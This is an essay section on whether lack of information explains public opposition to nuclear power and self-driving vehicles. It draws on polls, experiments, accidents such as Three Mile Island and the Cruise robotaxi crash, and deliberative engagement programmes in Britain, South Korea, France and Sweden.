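The way a crash is reported can also affect how safe people think self-driving vehicles are. In a survey experiment, 600 drivers in Britain and Hong Kong read news reports of an imaginary fatal accident. Drivers who read a report containing subjective information thought the vehicles were less safe than drivers who read a factual report did. In another experiment, researchers showed people positive, negative or mixed online comments about the vehicles. Attitudes did not differ between the groups, but people who read mixed comments saw the most risk. Campaigners who judge by responses to purely positive messages may therefore underestimate how much risk people see when they hear both sides.

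Even changing a technology's name can affect how people react to it. Penn State researchers altered the captions on companies' promotional messages and found that the term "self-driving cars" seemed to make people less excited. If a campaign introduces facts and a friendlier name together, its organizers can't tell which of them worked.

In *Understanding Attitudes toward Autonomous Vehicle in Tort Liability*, Cho (2026) plans a much larger trial to test whether legal information changes how people judge self-driving cars. Thousands of participants will watch videos, some about the purposes of accident law, and then judge who is liable in a case. Cho writes in the registration that if information reduces "bias", public education could help people to adopt the vehicles. But people who judge a company less harshly after a crash may still not want to ride in its cars. It is also debatable whether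 the harsher judgement is a bias.

### The best evidence that teaching works

The strongest support for the deficit model comes from research on genetically modified food. *Modifying attitudes about modified foods* (McPhetres et al., 2019) describes a five-week experiment in which American undergraduates learned the basic science of genetic modification. The students came to view the food more favourably, were more willing to eat it, and thought it less risky. In the paper's surveys, knowledge of genetic modification predicted attitudes better than general science knowledge did.

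It makes sense that a course would work better than a single statistic. A lesson in basic genetics can correct the belief that only genetically modified tomatoes contain genes. Telling people that most scientists think the tomatoes are safe doesn't correct that belief and relies on their trust in scientists.

These results are good evidence that ignorance can cause some opposition, and critics who say that teaching never works are wrong. But students are used to being taught, and few other people would take a course on reactors. Also, eating a tomato is a personal choice, unlike building a reactor.

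### Why favourable facts are not a fair test

Most of these experiments give people facts that all point one way. Bisconti showed people a chart on which nuclear energy does best, but not one of construction costs. The firm's survey openly offers strategies for "moving fence-sitters to more firmly favorable opinions" (Bisconti Research, 2026). The makers of the explanatory video about self-driving vehicles meant it to be objective, but it discussed only potential benefits. The developer Zoox supplied the driving footage, in which nothing went wrong.

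One could just as easily choose facts that point the other way. *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception* (2025), a laboratory experiment, used two kinds of script about self-driving vehicles. The high-risk script said that these vehicles have more accidents than human drivers, though with less serious injuries. The low-risk script emphasised their safety benefits.

People who become more favourable after good news and less favourable after bad news are responding to information, but this doesn't show that they objected out of ignorance. To show that, researchers would have to give people a fair selection of facts and find that support still rises. Organisers of citizen deliberations try to write balanced briefings, but sponsors of advertising campaigns have little reason to.

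Participants may also guess what the researchers want to hear and answer accordingly. A control group reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since people who have watched seven minutes on the benefits of self-driving vehicles can guess the purpose more easily than people who have watched a video about Uber. Asking again weeks later would help, because many would have forgotten what they were supposed to say, and it would also show whether the change had lasted. The nuclear message experiment took participants about five minutes, and its authors acknowledge that they can't say how long any effects lasted.

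### A trial that could settle it

A decisive trial would need a lesson about the technology that both supporters and opponents had approved. For robotaxis, the lesson would include Waymo's crash record and the fact that other operators don't publish their mileage. Researchers would randomly assign people to this lesson, an equally long lesson about something else, or a lesson about the company and its regulator. The last lesson would test whether trust matters more than technical facts. *Care, competency, or honesty* (Ho, Kim and colleagues) similarly compared emergency messages about nuclear accidents that stressed the government's competence, care or honesty.

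Some participants should also hear an opposing message afterwards, as they would outside the laboratory. Bolsen, Druckman and Cook (2013) used this idea to study whether people still respond to evidence about nuclear power when told that science has become politicised.

The researchers would test people's knowledge and attitudes before the lesson, then one week and six months after it. To measure behaviour, they could again offer people a free robotaxi ride or, for nuclear power, ask them to sign a petition for or against a reactor. They would need about 1,600 people in each group at the end to have a good chance of detecting an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation, and more at the start because some would drop out.

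If the deficit model is right, the lesson should have the largest effect on people who began with the most misconceptions that made the technology look bad. Researchers would have identified these people before the lesson, so they could compare them across the groups. If these people learn the facts, still know them six months later and remain as opposed as similar people in the control group, their misconceptions were not the reason for their opposition. If they don't learn the facts, the trial shows only that the lesson didn't work and doesn't test the model.

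## Do accidents and first-hand experience change minds more than information?

Few people will ever study reactors, but most have heard of Chernobyl. Such accidents allow another test of the deficit model, because a population's technical knowledge changes slowly. If public opinion changes sharply within months of one, ignorance can't be the whole cause.

An accident also teaches people something, though, so a fall in support after one doesn't prove that facts are unimportant.

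### Three nuclear accidents

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted, releasing little radiation. In CBS News polls, some of them run with The New York Times, approval of building more nuclear plants fell from 69 per cent of Americans in 1977 to 46 per cent in April 1979. Approval was 34 per cent after Chernobyl in 1986. It had recovered to 57 per cent by 2008, then fell to 43 per cent just after a tsunami caused meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan in March 2011.

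Americans probably knew more about reactors in 1979 than in 1977, since journalists had spent weeks explaining how water cools a reactor core. They also learned, correctly, that an accident engineers had considered very unlikely could happen at an ordinary American plant. A defender of the deficit model can reply that people also drew a wrong lesson from the accident, because it exposed the public to very little radiation.

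Fukushima's effect on American support for nuclear power seems to have been brief. Frank Newport of Gallup reported in *Americans Still Favor Nuclear Power a Year After Fukushima* (2012) that 57 per cent favoured nuclear energy, the same as just before the accident. In Switzerland, Vivianne Visschers and Michael Siegrist surveyed the same 790 people before and after the accident. On average they became less favourable towards nuclear power, but those with more trust beforehand tended to have more trust afterwards. People seem to interpret an accident partly according to what they already think of the industry.

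Support for nuclear energy in Gallup's longer series doesn't follow accidents closely. It peaked at 62 per cent in 2010, according to Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* A majority opposed nuclear energy only in 2016, five years after Fukushima. Support then recovered to 55 per cent in 2023 and 61 per cent in March 2025. Bisconti (2026), the industry's pollster, reports a steadier rise in *2026 National Nuclear Energy Public Opinion Survey*, from about half in 1983 to 77 per cent in May 2026.

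### How the question changes the answer

In Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026), fewer than half of Americans wanted more emphasis on nuclear power. The level of support depends on what pollsters ask:

| What people were asked to support | Pollster | In favour |
|---|---|---|
| Using nuclear energy for electricity | Bisconti, May 2026 | 77% |
| Definitely building more plants | Bisconti, May 2026 | 71% |
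| Using nuclear energy for electricity | Gallup, March 2025 | 61% |
| More nuclear energy and more plants | Pew, spring 2025 | 59% |
| More emphasis on nuclear power | Gallup, March 2026 | 46% |
| A nuclear plant in their area | Gallup, March 2026 | 45% |

(ANS Nuclear Cafe reports the Pew figure.)

Bisconti and Gallup got different answers even to nearly the same question. In 2025 Bisconti found 72 per cent in favour of nuclear power, 11 points more than Gallup. Question order may be part of the reason. The *2025 National Nuclear Energy Public Opinion Survey* (Bisconti, 2025) began by asking how important it was for electricity to be reliable, affordable and clean. People who have just called all of these important may be more likely to favour a power source that is said to offer them. Bisconti's figures for and against also add up to 100 per cent, so they include no undecided group.

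A single figure therefore means little, and one pollster's number shouldn't be compared with another's from an earlier year. Changes in the answers to the same question are more informative. Gallup's trend tables (2026) show that 34 per cent of Americans favoured a nuclear plant in their area in 2001, 40 per cent in 2007 and 45 per cent in 2026, so even the least popular proposal has gained support.

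### Why support recovered

Energy prices are one possible explanation for the changes in support for nuclear energy, but the recent timing fits poorly. Gallup notes that petrol was cheap in 2016, when support was lowest, and suggests that high inflation since 2021 may have helped it recover. In Bisconti's 2026 survey, 44 per cent of those who called energy a very serious problem strongly favoured nuclear energy, compared with 20 per cent of everyone else. But the share of Americans who worried "a great deal" about the cost and availability of energy fell from 47 per cent in 2022 to 35 per cent in 2025, while support for nuclear energy was growing.

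Concern about the climate can't explain much of the latest rise in Gallup's series either. The increase between 2023 and 2025 came mainly from Republicans (up 12 points) and independents (up 8), who care less than Democrats about whether a power source helps with climate change. Democrats' support has grown over a longer period, and climate concern may well have persuaded some of them. Pew Research Center found that 52 per cent of Democrats favoured expanding nuclear power, up 15 points since 2020.

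Party politics could also have helped, because nuclear power is no longer clearly associated with one party. In 2024, large majorities of both parties in Congress voted for a law to speed up reactor licensing. Democrats who take cues from Democratic politicians now have less reason to object to nuclear power. In Gallup's 2026 poll, Democrats and Republicans were 10 points apart on whether to put more emphasis on nuclear power, and 59 points apart on wind. This is consistent with voters following their leaders, but politicians may equally have noticed that voters had changed their minds.

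The deficit model would explain the recovery by better information, but the past year's survey data count against that. The share of Bisconti's respondents who felt very or somewhat well informed about nuclear energy fell from 62 per cent in 2025 to 51 per cent in 2026, while support rose by 5 points. People can feel less informed without knowing less, but the share who associated nuclear energy "a lot" with clean air rose only from 42 to 44 per cent, and the share who had heard of small modular reactors slipped from 26 to 24 per cent. Bisconti suggests that people may have realised how little they knew as nuclear energy became a bigger topic, which is plausible but would mean that they became more favourable at the same time.

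Information looks more important over a longer period. ecoAmerica's *Momentum Builds for Nuclear as Americans Push for Clean Energy Solutions* (2025) reports that support rose by 9 points between 2018 and 2025, while the share who said that nuclear plants generate electricity reliably rose by 10 points, to 74 per cent. Nuclear plants are reliable, so people may have learned this and then become supporters, or they may have become supporters first and then started to think better of nuclear power in every respect. Concern doesn't always fall as support rises. Among Republicans, the strongest supporters, the share with concerns about health and safety rose from 67 to 72 per cent.

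The recovery probably has several causes, and none of these polls can measure their relative importance. Better knowledge seems unlikely to have been the main cause in the past year, because the available measures of knowledge hardly improved.

### People who live near reactors

People who live near American nuclear plants are unusually favourable to them. In Bisconti's 2022 survey of plant neighbours, 78 per cent said a new reactor at the nearest site would be acceptable, and 86 per cent said the same of a small modular reactor. In 2026, 70 per cent of the general public told Bisconti that adding a small modular reactor next to one of the plants nearest to them would be acceptable. The question for neighbours described these reactors as "innovative" and "a new advanced alternative", which may explain some of the difference.

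Neighbours may have grown used to the plant, or learned how it works. But a plant also brings jobs and tax revenue, and people who dislike reactors tend not to buy houses near them. Some neighbours may also keep quiet about their doubts, like the Cumbrian farmers whose relatives worked at Sellafield. To find out whether living near a reactor changes minds, researchers would have to interview residents before a company proposed one, then follow them for years, including those who moved away.

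### Fear of self-driving vehicles since 2016

AAA, an American motoring organisation, has asked drivers for a decade whether they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle. AAA itself and trade publications, from Automotive Fleet to F&I and Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025), reported these results:

| AAA survey | Afraid |
|---|---|
| Early 2016 | 75% |
| Early 2017 | 78% |
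| Late 2017 | 63% |
| Spring 2018 | 73% |
| 2022 | 55% |
| 2023 | 68% |
| 2024 | 66% |
| January 2025 | 61% |

The 2018 jump in drivers' fear looks like the effect of an accident. Insurance Journal's *American Drivers Grow More Afraid of Driverless Vehicles* (2018) reported it two months after Uber's test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg. The bigger jump between 2022 and 2023 has no equally obvious cause. AAA's director of automotive research said the organisation was "not expecting such a dramatic decline in trust" (AASHTO Journal, 2023).

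The older and newer figures may not be comparable. In Automotive Fleet's *Americans Remain Wary of Self-Driving Cars* (2017), 4 per cent of drivers were unsure, but by 2024 a quarter were. AAA may have changed how it offered the "unsure" answer, which would lower the share who chose "afraid" even if drivers were no less afraid.

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) provides better data on how attitudes changed over time. Every year, researchers showed people a video explaining the levels of automation, then analysed the answers of licensed drivers who reported at least some understanding. Comfort with fully self-driving taxis and trust in fully self-driving vehicles to avoid crashes both fell between 2019 and 2025. Because people received the same definitions each year, confusion about what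 "self-driving" means is unlikely to explain the decline.

Of the drivers surveyed, 316 answered near both the start and the end of this period. More than half of those who first wanted a self-driving car later chose less automation, while about half of those who first wanted little or no automation later chose more. Some of this movement could be chance, because someone who gives an extreme answer on a whim can only move towards the middle next time. But chance movements should roughly cancel out across the group, and the published figures imply that the share who preferred a self-driving car fell from 34 to 25 per cent.

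Trust in driver assistance rose over the same years, which fits the idea that experience reassures people. Most newer cars have driver assistance, so many people have used it. Few have been in a robotaxi, and far more have read about one driving past a stopped school bus. Automotive Fleet reported in 2016 that drivers whose cars had driver-assistance features were 75 per cent more likely to trust self-driving technology. But people who distrust the features may avoid buying cars that have them.

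The latest figures are slightly better for the industry. YouGov found 26 per cent of Americans enthusiastic about driverless cars in March 2025, 25 per cent that September and 32 per cent in May 2026, a rise that chance would not easily explain. These changes don't closely follow changes in understanding, since J.D. Power found that understanding improved between 2024 and 2026 while confidence stayed the same.

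### Cruise's crash and Waymo's freeways

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman, throwing her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise's staff didn't tell regulators about the dragging when they met the next day. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because the company had misrepresented the safety of its vehicles. In November 2024, the US Department of Justice announced that Cruise had admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation. The report left out the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

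AAA's national surveys show no detectable change in fear of self-driving cars after the San Francisco crash and cover-up, with 68 per cent of drivers afraid in early 2023 and 66 per cent in early 2024. If trust matters more than facts about the technology, the scandal should have done great damage. CollisionWeek's *AAA Survey Says Fear of Self-Driving Cars Persists* (2024) reported that fear had not fallen after its spike a year earlier. Fear was already so high that the scandal had fewer people left to frighten, and it might otherwise have fallen. A national poll could also miss a large change in San Francisco. Still, the case is a reason not to assume that every notorious accident changes public opinion.

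Waymo's most recent trouble injured no one. In November 2026, California barred its driverless cars from freeways because several drove into a stretch closed for construction and one tried to get past police cars that were holding traffic back. Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) that Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips nationwide but kept serving city streets.

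The national polls described here all predate the ban, so they can't show whether it changed anyone's mind. According to YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal*, people's general impression of the company had already worsened in 2026, although more of them would consider using it. If a poll after the ban shows a worse impression, researchers will need to allow for this earlier decline.

### Riders and everyone else

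People who have ridden in a driverless car are much more comfortable with riding in one than people who have not. In Pew Research Center's February 2026 survey, 40 per cent of past riders would be very or extremely comfortable doing so, compared with 5 per cent of those who had never ridden in one. *America meets the self-driving car* (Batur and Pendyala, 2026), which surveyed 8,567 American adults, found that 72 per cent of past riders would be at least somewhat comfortable riding alone, compared with 21 per cent of others.

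Self-selection could explain the gap, since people who choose to ride were probably more willing to begin with. By Batur and Pendyala's figures, the gap would appear even if riding had never changed anyone's mind, provided that about 20 per cent of comfortable people had taken a ride and only 3 per cent of everyone else had. Differences of that size are common in the survey. Adults aged 25 to 44 were more than ten times as likely to have ridden as those aged 65 or over, and people with graduate degrees were nearly six times as likely as people with only some college education.

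Some of these "riders" may never have been in a driverless car. Pew put the share at 5 per cent of Americans, Batur and Pendyala at 7 per cent, and a Gallup poll in October 2025 at about 10 per cent, according to the Miami Herald. The share should not have fallen as the services expanded, so some people may be counting trips in cars with driver assistance.

People can enjoy a ride in a self-driving car and still have doubts, even when they are well disposed and the trip is gentle. Madridano Carrasco, Palos Lorite and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the acceptance of autonomous vehicles in the future*, questioned 27 volunteers only after they had gone once round a 600-metre circuit in Spain. The car drove at up to 30 kilometres an hour, organisers kept other traffic away, and an expert sat on board. Everyone called the experience positive, and 26 people said they felt safe, but 78 per cent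 were still worried about using such a vehicle.

In *What drives people to accept automated vehicles?* (2018), Xu, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 300 Chinese students before and after a ride in an automated vehicle. The students trusted the car more afterwards, which is reasonable evidence that a ride can change minds. However, everyone took the ride, so there was no control group, and the students may have answered favourably out of politeness after a free trip.

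Comparing attitudes across places gives mixed results. In the 2026 Texas poll, people in Austin, where Waymo started earlier, were more likely to consider self-driving vehicles safe than people in Dallas or Houston. GWI's *Autonomous vehicles* (2025) reports that 30 per cent of Californians were very or extremely comfortable riding in one, a higher share than elsewhere. But in Los Angeles, where Waymo also operates, hardly anyone considered its cars safe from crashes. Companies also choose where to launch and may prefer cities with many keen customers, so a fair comparison would need surveys from before the cars arrived, both in cities that got them and in cities that didn't.

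Riding may also change some attitudes but not others. Past riders in Batur and Pendyala's survey were about three times as likely as other people to trust AI-powered transport, but no less likely to want communities to have a say or to want a way to take manual control.

### A fair test of riding

A lottery is the best way to deal with self-selection. Researchers would recruit people in a city with robotaxis, including people who don't want to ride, and measure their attitudes. They would then give vouchers for several free trips to a randomly chosen half and survey everyone again after a month and after a year.

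Researchers should compare everyone who got a voucher with everyone who didn't, whether or not they rode, because comparing only the riders would reintroduce self-selection. Suppose 60 per cent of the voucher group ride and 10 per cent of the others do, and the voucher group ends up 10 percentage points more likely to be comfortable. The vouchers caused an extra half of the group to ride. If the vouchers affected comfort only through the rides, riding made those people about 20 points more likely to be comfortable (10 ÷ 0.5). This estimate doesn't cover people who would refuse a free trip, who may be the most determined opponents.

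If riding in self-driving cars turns out to make people more accepting of them, defenders of the deficit model can reasonably say that experience is a form of knowledge. A passenger who falsely believed that the car couldn't stop for a cyclist or wait for a child to cross may see it do both. But a ride provides almost no evidence about how often the car crashes. A car ten times as dangerous as a human driver would still complete more than 99.9 per cent of five-mile trips without injuring anyone. A passenger who gets out convinced that the car rarely crashes is relying on very weak evidence, even if the belief is true.

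People who ride in self-driving cars also tend to learn about them. A spokesman quoted in AAA Oregon/Idaho's *For many Americans, concept of self-driving is cause for concern* expected personal experience to ease people's fears, and described his own trip in Arizona as exciting. But he had also learned beforehand how the car's sensors detect the road, so we can't tell from his case whether the ride or the information helped.

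To test whether riding in a self-driving car changes minds by informing people or by getting them used to the car, researchers could randomly assign people to a ride, a lesson, both or neither. Before and after, they would ask participants how often the cars crash and how the cars respond when a cyclist swerves. The deficit model's defenders would have a good case if riding made people more comfortable only when it corrected these beliefs. People who became more comfortable without changing their beliefs would simply have grown used to the car.

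The most useful participants would be people like the woman leaving the party, who already believes the crash figures but is frightened by the empty driver's seat. She has few mistaken beliefs about crashes for more facts to correct. If ten free rides made her comfortable, familiarity would explain the change much better than information.

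## How engagement programmes try to inform people without persuading them

A robotaxi company knows how often its cars have nearly hit someone and which situations still worry its engineers, but a woman who cycles past those cars every morning doesn't. Anyone who tries to inform her has to choose which facts to tell her, and even accurate facts can be one-sided, like Bisconti's chart of how reliably power plants run.

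It isn't wrong for facts to persuade people. A cyclist who changes her mind about self-driving cars after seeing their crash record has learned something. The danger is that someone picks facts to get a particular answer while claiming to be neutral. This risk is greatest in a deliberation, because participants depend on the organisers for most of what they learn.

The political scientist James Fishkin devised one widely used method, deliberative polling, in 1988. As Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* explains, researchers poll a random sample, send them a balanced briefing and bring them together for a weekend to talk in small groups and question competing experts. Then they ask the original questions again. Fishkin's centre takes the changes in the answers to show what the whole public would conclude if it knew more, which is true only if the weekend was fair.

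In Britain, a government programme called Sciencewise helps officials run smaller, more open-ended workshops. Its rules come from its January 2018 guide, *The Government's Approach to Public Dialogue on Science and Technology*. In January 2026, the programme was still offering to pay up to half of a project's cost, according to Government Science and Engineering's *Sciencewise bringing the public voice into science and policy making* (2026).

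### Setting the question

If organisers ask whether to build new nuclear power stations, participants can only say yes or no. Sciencewise suggests asking how the country should meet its energy needs, so that people can compare reactors with wind farms or better insulation. But a broad question can produce answers too vague for a minister to use, so Sciencewise also wants every dialogue to have a clear link to a decision.

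It is hard to ask a neutral question about a half-finished project. In 2017, South Korea's government asked citizens only whether to finish two partly built reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, after it had already stopped construction. According to Participedia, a website that documents exercises like this one, critics thought the stoppage put pressure on participants to vote against the reactors. The $1.4 billion already spent could equally have put pressure on them to vote in favour.

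The British government held a dialogue on self-driving vehicles in 2018, with support from Sciencewise. *CAV public acceptability dialogue* (McCool, 2019) lists the research questions ("CAV" stands for connected and automated vehicle). They include what would relieve people's concerns and how best to communicate with the public, but none is directly about whether Britain should have the vehicles. The organisers' list of possible effects to discuss, which they didn't intend to be complete, includes reduced congestion but not increased congestion.

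### Recruiting the participants

The South Korean organisers surveyed 20,000 people, sampled by region, sex and age, rather than issuing an open invitation, which would attract mostly engineers and campaigners. From the 5,981 who were interested in taking part, they drew 500 at random, balancing the group by sex, age and opinion of the reactors, and 471 stayed to the end. Balancing opinions keeps either side from being overrepresented, but it can't remove the difference between people who are willing to spend a month studying reactors and people who aren't. A national sample also includes few people who live beside the site.

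Recruiters for the British dialogue said only that it was about "the future of transport", to avoid attracting people with a special interest in self-driving cars. They also paid participants, which helps to bring in people who aren't keen enough to come unpaid. About 160 people attended in five places. That is enough people to find out what reasons people have, but too few to estimate how many Britons share them. Sciencewise doesn't claim that its dialogues are fully representative.

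### Writing and checking the briefing

Organisers can write the briefing themselves or let each side write its own part. The South Koreans did both in their 70-page sourcebook. The organising committee wrote the first two chapters, on the process and on the science and history of nuclear power, and each side wrote one of the next two. Half the copies had the two sides' chapters in reverse order, in case people gave more weight to whatever they read first. Participedia reports that nuclear energy experts checked the numbers but nobody reviewed the other arguments.

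An argument can mislead even when its numbers are correct, so checking them is not enough. A supporter of nuclear power could give the death rate from routine operation and leave out accidents, and an opponent could describe Chernobyl without mentioning deaths from coal. *Developing Materials for Deliberative Forums*, an American guide, recommends representing the public's main concerns fairly and including the important drawbacks of every option. A briefing on robotaxis would then have to include the risk that allowing them puts taxi drivers out of work, and the crashes that human drivers would keep causing under a ban.

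False claims should be corrected even in a balanced briefing, for example if one side writes that a power reactor can explode like an atomic bomb. But whoever decides which disputes are settled has a lot of influence, so it helps to publish the briefing, as deliberative pollsters do, and let outsiders complain about it. Sciencewise wants interested groups to help oversee the materials. In the British dialogue, an oversight group and a group of specialists reviewed the materials.

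Trying the vehicles is another way for participants to learn about them. At three of the five British locations, participants could try a simulator, a highly automated car or a self-driving pod. The organisers had considered offering rides to some people in every location, but worried that the riders would influence the rest of their group. Having two locations without rides also let them compare people who had tried the technology with people who hadn't. McCool acknowledges that the treat of trying the technology may have made participants more positive overall.

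### Choosing specialists and asking for more

Organisers' choice of specialists limits whom participants can question. The Department for Transport's *CAV Public Acceptability Dialogue* (2019), the independent evaluation of the British dialogue, recommends choosing specialists who represent a range of interests and can explain views other than their own. Specialists should also stay out of the group that checks for fairness, because they would be helping to oversee an event at which they speak. The magazine GPSJ reported that one of the expert speakers in an earlier Sciencewise dialogue on stem cells also sat on the oversight group, though he may have been fair.

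Fishkin and Luskin, in *The Academic debate*, describe sessions in which competing experts and politicians appear before the participants. The South Koreans gave each side two minutes to answer a question, two to rebut the other side and one to respond. Equal time is harder to arrange when people disagree about how many sides there are or who belongs to each. In 2026, Asia Business Daily's *Electricity Plan Experts '6 From Civic Groups vs 1 From Nuclear'* reported complaints that a South Korean committee on electricity planning had six experts from civic groups and one from the nuclear field.

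Participants also need a way to ask for evidence that the organisers didn't think of. In the reactor deliberation, participants had about a month to send questions to experts on both sides. At the final meeting, each group of nine or ten people agreed on one question for each side in every session. Many participants complained that an hour was too short for everyone to speak, and that choosing the question used up much of it. Sometimes the experts won't know the answer, but organisers have time to look for it if meetings are several weeks apart, as they were in Britain.

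### Reporting and responding

A deliberative poll produces percentages, so its organisers have less room to interpret what people meant, though they still choose which percentages to emphasise. A dialogue report summarises hours of conversation, and the choice of quotations could make a group sound enthusiastic or hostile. Sciencewise tries to limit this by involving participants in the reporting and requiring reports to explain disagreements as carefully as agreements. The British evaluators also warned against highlighting differences between groups, such as older and younger participants, because readers may take them out of context.

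Ministers still make the decision. Under the Sciencewise rules, officials must be willing and able to change their minds. They must also explain why they adopt or reject what participants recommend, but the rules set no deadline. Evaluators usually finish at about the same time as the project, so they can't see what the government does next. Those who studied the self-driving dialogue got a few extra weeks and recommended making a longer period standard. South Korea's president, by contrast, announced his response two days after the committee reported.

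### France's local information commissions

A deliberation may last a few days, but people who live near a nuclear power station will have new questions over the decades it runs. In France, they can take these to a permanent local information commission. CLI de Chinon, the commission for a power station in the Loire valley, traces the system to a government circular of 1981. A 2006 law gave the commissions legal status, which ANCCLI (2026), their national federation, calls a decisive turning point. ASN, then the French nuclear regulator, counted 35 commissions. Their members include local politicians, environmental groups, trade unions and specialists, so supporters and opponents of nuclear power can sit on the same commission.

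The commissions can check what the operator tells them. *Amendement n° CE182*, by a group of French MPs (Cordier, Cinieri and colleagues), says the commissions question operators and regulators, carry out counter-analyses and take part in inspections. ANCCLI's guide for new members (2020) says they can also commission studies and take environmental samples. The Cumbrian farmers asked for caesium measurements from before Chernobyl and never got the right ones, but a commission that had been sampling the fells for years would have had its own measurements.

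Some commissions also propose changes. The one at Gravelines, on the Channel coast, asked for a floating barrier in the outer harbour (ASNR, *Les commissions locales d'information*, 2026). The national federation reviewed the regulator's draft opinion on Cigéo, a planned underground repository for radioactive waste, and published its own opinion (ANCCLI, 2025). Such reviews are easier now that the regulator's technical advisers publish their assessments, which ASN says they have done since March 2016.

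Independent checking costs money, and the commissions have had little. In 2011, a member of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, passed on the federation's complaint that a commission needed €150,000 a year and had about €20,000. According to a government answer there, the state raised its total support to €1 million in 2012, which would have been about €26,000 for each of the 38 commissions of the time if they had shared all of it. The law also allowed them a share of a tax on nuclear sites, but the government had never put this into practice because it was too complicated.

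The commissions also have trouble reaching the public. Most French people don't look for regular information about nuclear power, as five commissions acknowledged in Loiret's *Synthèse atelier collaboratif du 10 décembre 2024* (2025). People who live near a commission may therefore learn hardly anything from it, even if its members are very well informed. This matters less if they trust one of the members, since they can then rely on that person's judgement instead of studying the subject themselves.

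### Paying critics to hire experts

Sweden has paid for independent expertise in planning a repository for spent nuclear fuel, using a fund that nuclear companies pay into for the cost of their waste. Municipalities that might host the repository could use this money to hire experts and inform residents, and from the mid-2000s environmental groups could apply for it too. The municipality could also refuse the repository in most circumstances, so its experts were advising on a real choice.

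MKG, one of the groups that received money, argued that the repository's copper canisters might corrode faster than the waste company expected. In January 2018, an environmental court advised the government not to approve the repository without better evidence about the canisters. The company supplied more evidence, and the government approved the plan in January 2022. The critics helped to make the company answer a technical objection that few residents could have raised by themselves.

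The company already has experts who select facts in its favour, so paying critics gives residents a second set of experts to compare them with. The critics can still be wrong, and they have their own reasons to select facts. The arrangement's weakness is that the authorities decide which critics qualify and can stop paying them.

### How to tell informing from persuading

A sceptic who wants to know whether an engagement programme is steering people could check whether:

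1. opponents of the technology, as well as supporters, have approved the briefing;
2. the sponsor can accept either outcome;
3. participants learn facts that favour each side;
4. the plan can still change.

Opponents may withhold approval for tactical reasons, because a boycott can discredit an event they expect to lose. In 2020, civil society groups stayed out of a South Korean deliberation on spent nuclear fuel, and a committee member who resigned called it "half-hearted", according to Asia Business Daily. The ministry replied that it had appointed neutral experts, following the example of the reactor deliberation. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the groups were avoiding a fair process or refusing to endorse an unfair one. This would be easier to judge if organisers published the changes opponents asked for and explained why they rejected any.

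A sponsor could show that it can accept either outcome by writing down beforehand what it would do after each. South Korea's president had promised to end nuclear power, and the Korea JoongAng Daily column *An unfair conclusion* accused the government of a methodical campaign against the two reactors. Any such campaign failed, because participants recommended finishing them. The president accepted that recommendation although it wasn't the one he had wanted, which is better evidence of openness than a promise made beforehand.

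What people learn can also reveal a bias. In the deliberation on spent fuel, the share of correct answers about energy imports rose from 48.2 to 68.5 per cent, according to Asia Business Daily's *Review Committee Concludes on "Centralized Interim Storage and Disposal" of Spent Nuclear Fuel*. Dependence on imported energy is a common argument for nuclear power, so a fair test would also check whether people had learned, for example, how long spent fuel stays dangerous. Although 96.1 per cent of participants found the materials helpful, people can also find one-sided materials helpful.

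A plan is easiest to change at the start, when it has the fewest details to discuss. If a company consults residents about robotaxis before choosing a city, they can only discuss robotaxis in general. Once it has bought the cars and rented a depot, residents can discuss real routes, but the company is unlikely to give up the project. Consulting them at both stages would help, provided the company says each time which decisions are still open.

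A change in average support is not on the list because it can't show whether anyone steered the participants. In a hypothetical example, 100 people rate their support for a robotaxi service from 1 to 7, and the average is 4. After a weekend of deliberation, 15 people have raised their rating by two points and 15 have lowered theirs by two. The average is still 4, although 30 people have changed their ratings. A company hoping for more support might think the weekend had failed, and a newspaper might wrongly report that nobody had changed their mind.

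The average also doesn't show whether the group became more divided. The two sides are closer if opponents moved towards support and supporters moved away from it. They are further apart if supporters became keener and opponents more hostile, as Kahan's research might suggest. To find out, organisers have to record each person's answers, as the British team did with numbered voting keypads. They also need a control group that answers twice without deliberating. If 20 out of 100 people in that group change their answers, the weekend probably explains only about 10 of the 30 changes.

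Published percentages can hide how many people changed their minds. In a Brazilian deliberative poll in 2009, the share of participants who wanted civil servants' pay rises to depend on productivity went from 69 to 71 per cent. Almost everyone may have kept their opinion, or dozens of people may have changed it in each direction. A large shift in one direction doesn't prove that organisers steered people, because a fair briefing could cause one by correcting a common mistake.

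### Wynne's objection and the practitioners' reply

Wynne's more basic objection is to why institutions hold these events. He thinks many now use dialogue to correct a lack of trust, much as they once used facts to correct a lack of knowledge, and still don't consider that people may have good reasons to distrust them.

As evidence, Wynne quotes the British government's 2004 plan for science, which promised debate early in a technology's development, before the technology could be "held back by public scepticism". The debates were to cover effects on health, safety, ethics and the environment. Wynne objects that this left out what the technologies were for and who wanted them. He argues that people who worry about unknown effects want the institution to admit that it can't foresee everything, to have a plan for surprises and to let others discuss its aims. He says they typically don't demand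 a ban.

Wynne also thinks it is futile to use dialogue to produce trust. Suppose a man starts asking his neighbour about her health so that she will trust him enough to lend him money. Once she notices his motive, she has a reason to trust him less. An institution can control only whether it deserves trust, and the public may still not trust it. An institution may still want to be trusted. Wynne accepts that it can have aims of its own, as long as it doesn't impose them on people while imagining that it is listening.

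In *The road ahead*, a collection of essays edited by Stilgoe, Stilgoe and Kathy Sykes, who chaired Sciencewise's steering group, argue that dialogue is valuable for what policymakers learn, such as a concern they had overlooked or a different way to regulate. If residents point out that a robotaxi has nowhere safe to stop outside a school, the city has learned something useful whether or not the dialogue increases trust. Stilgoe and Sykes deny that dialogue is a way to get permission for decisions already made, and they warn that holding one for the wrong reasons can damage trust.

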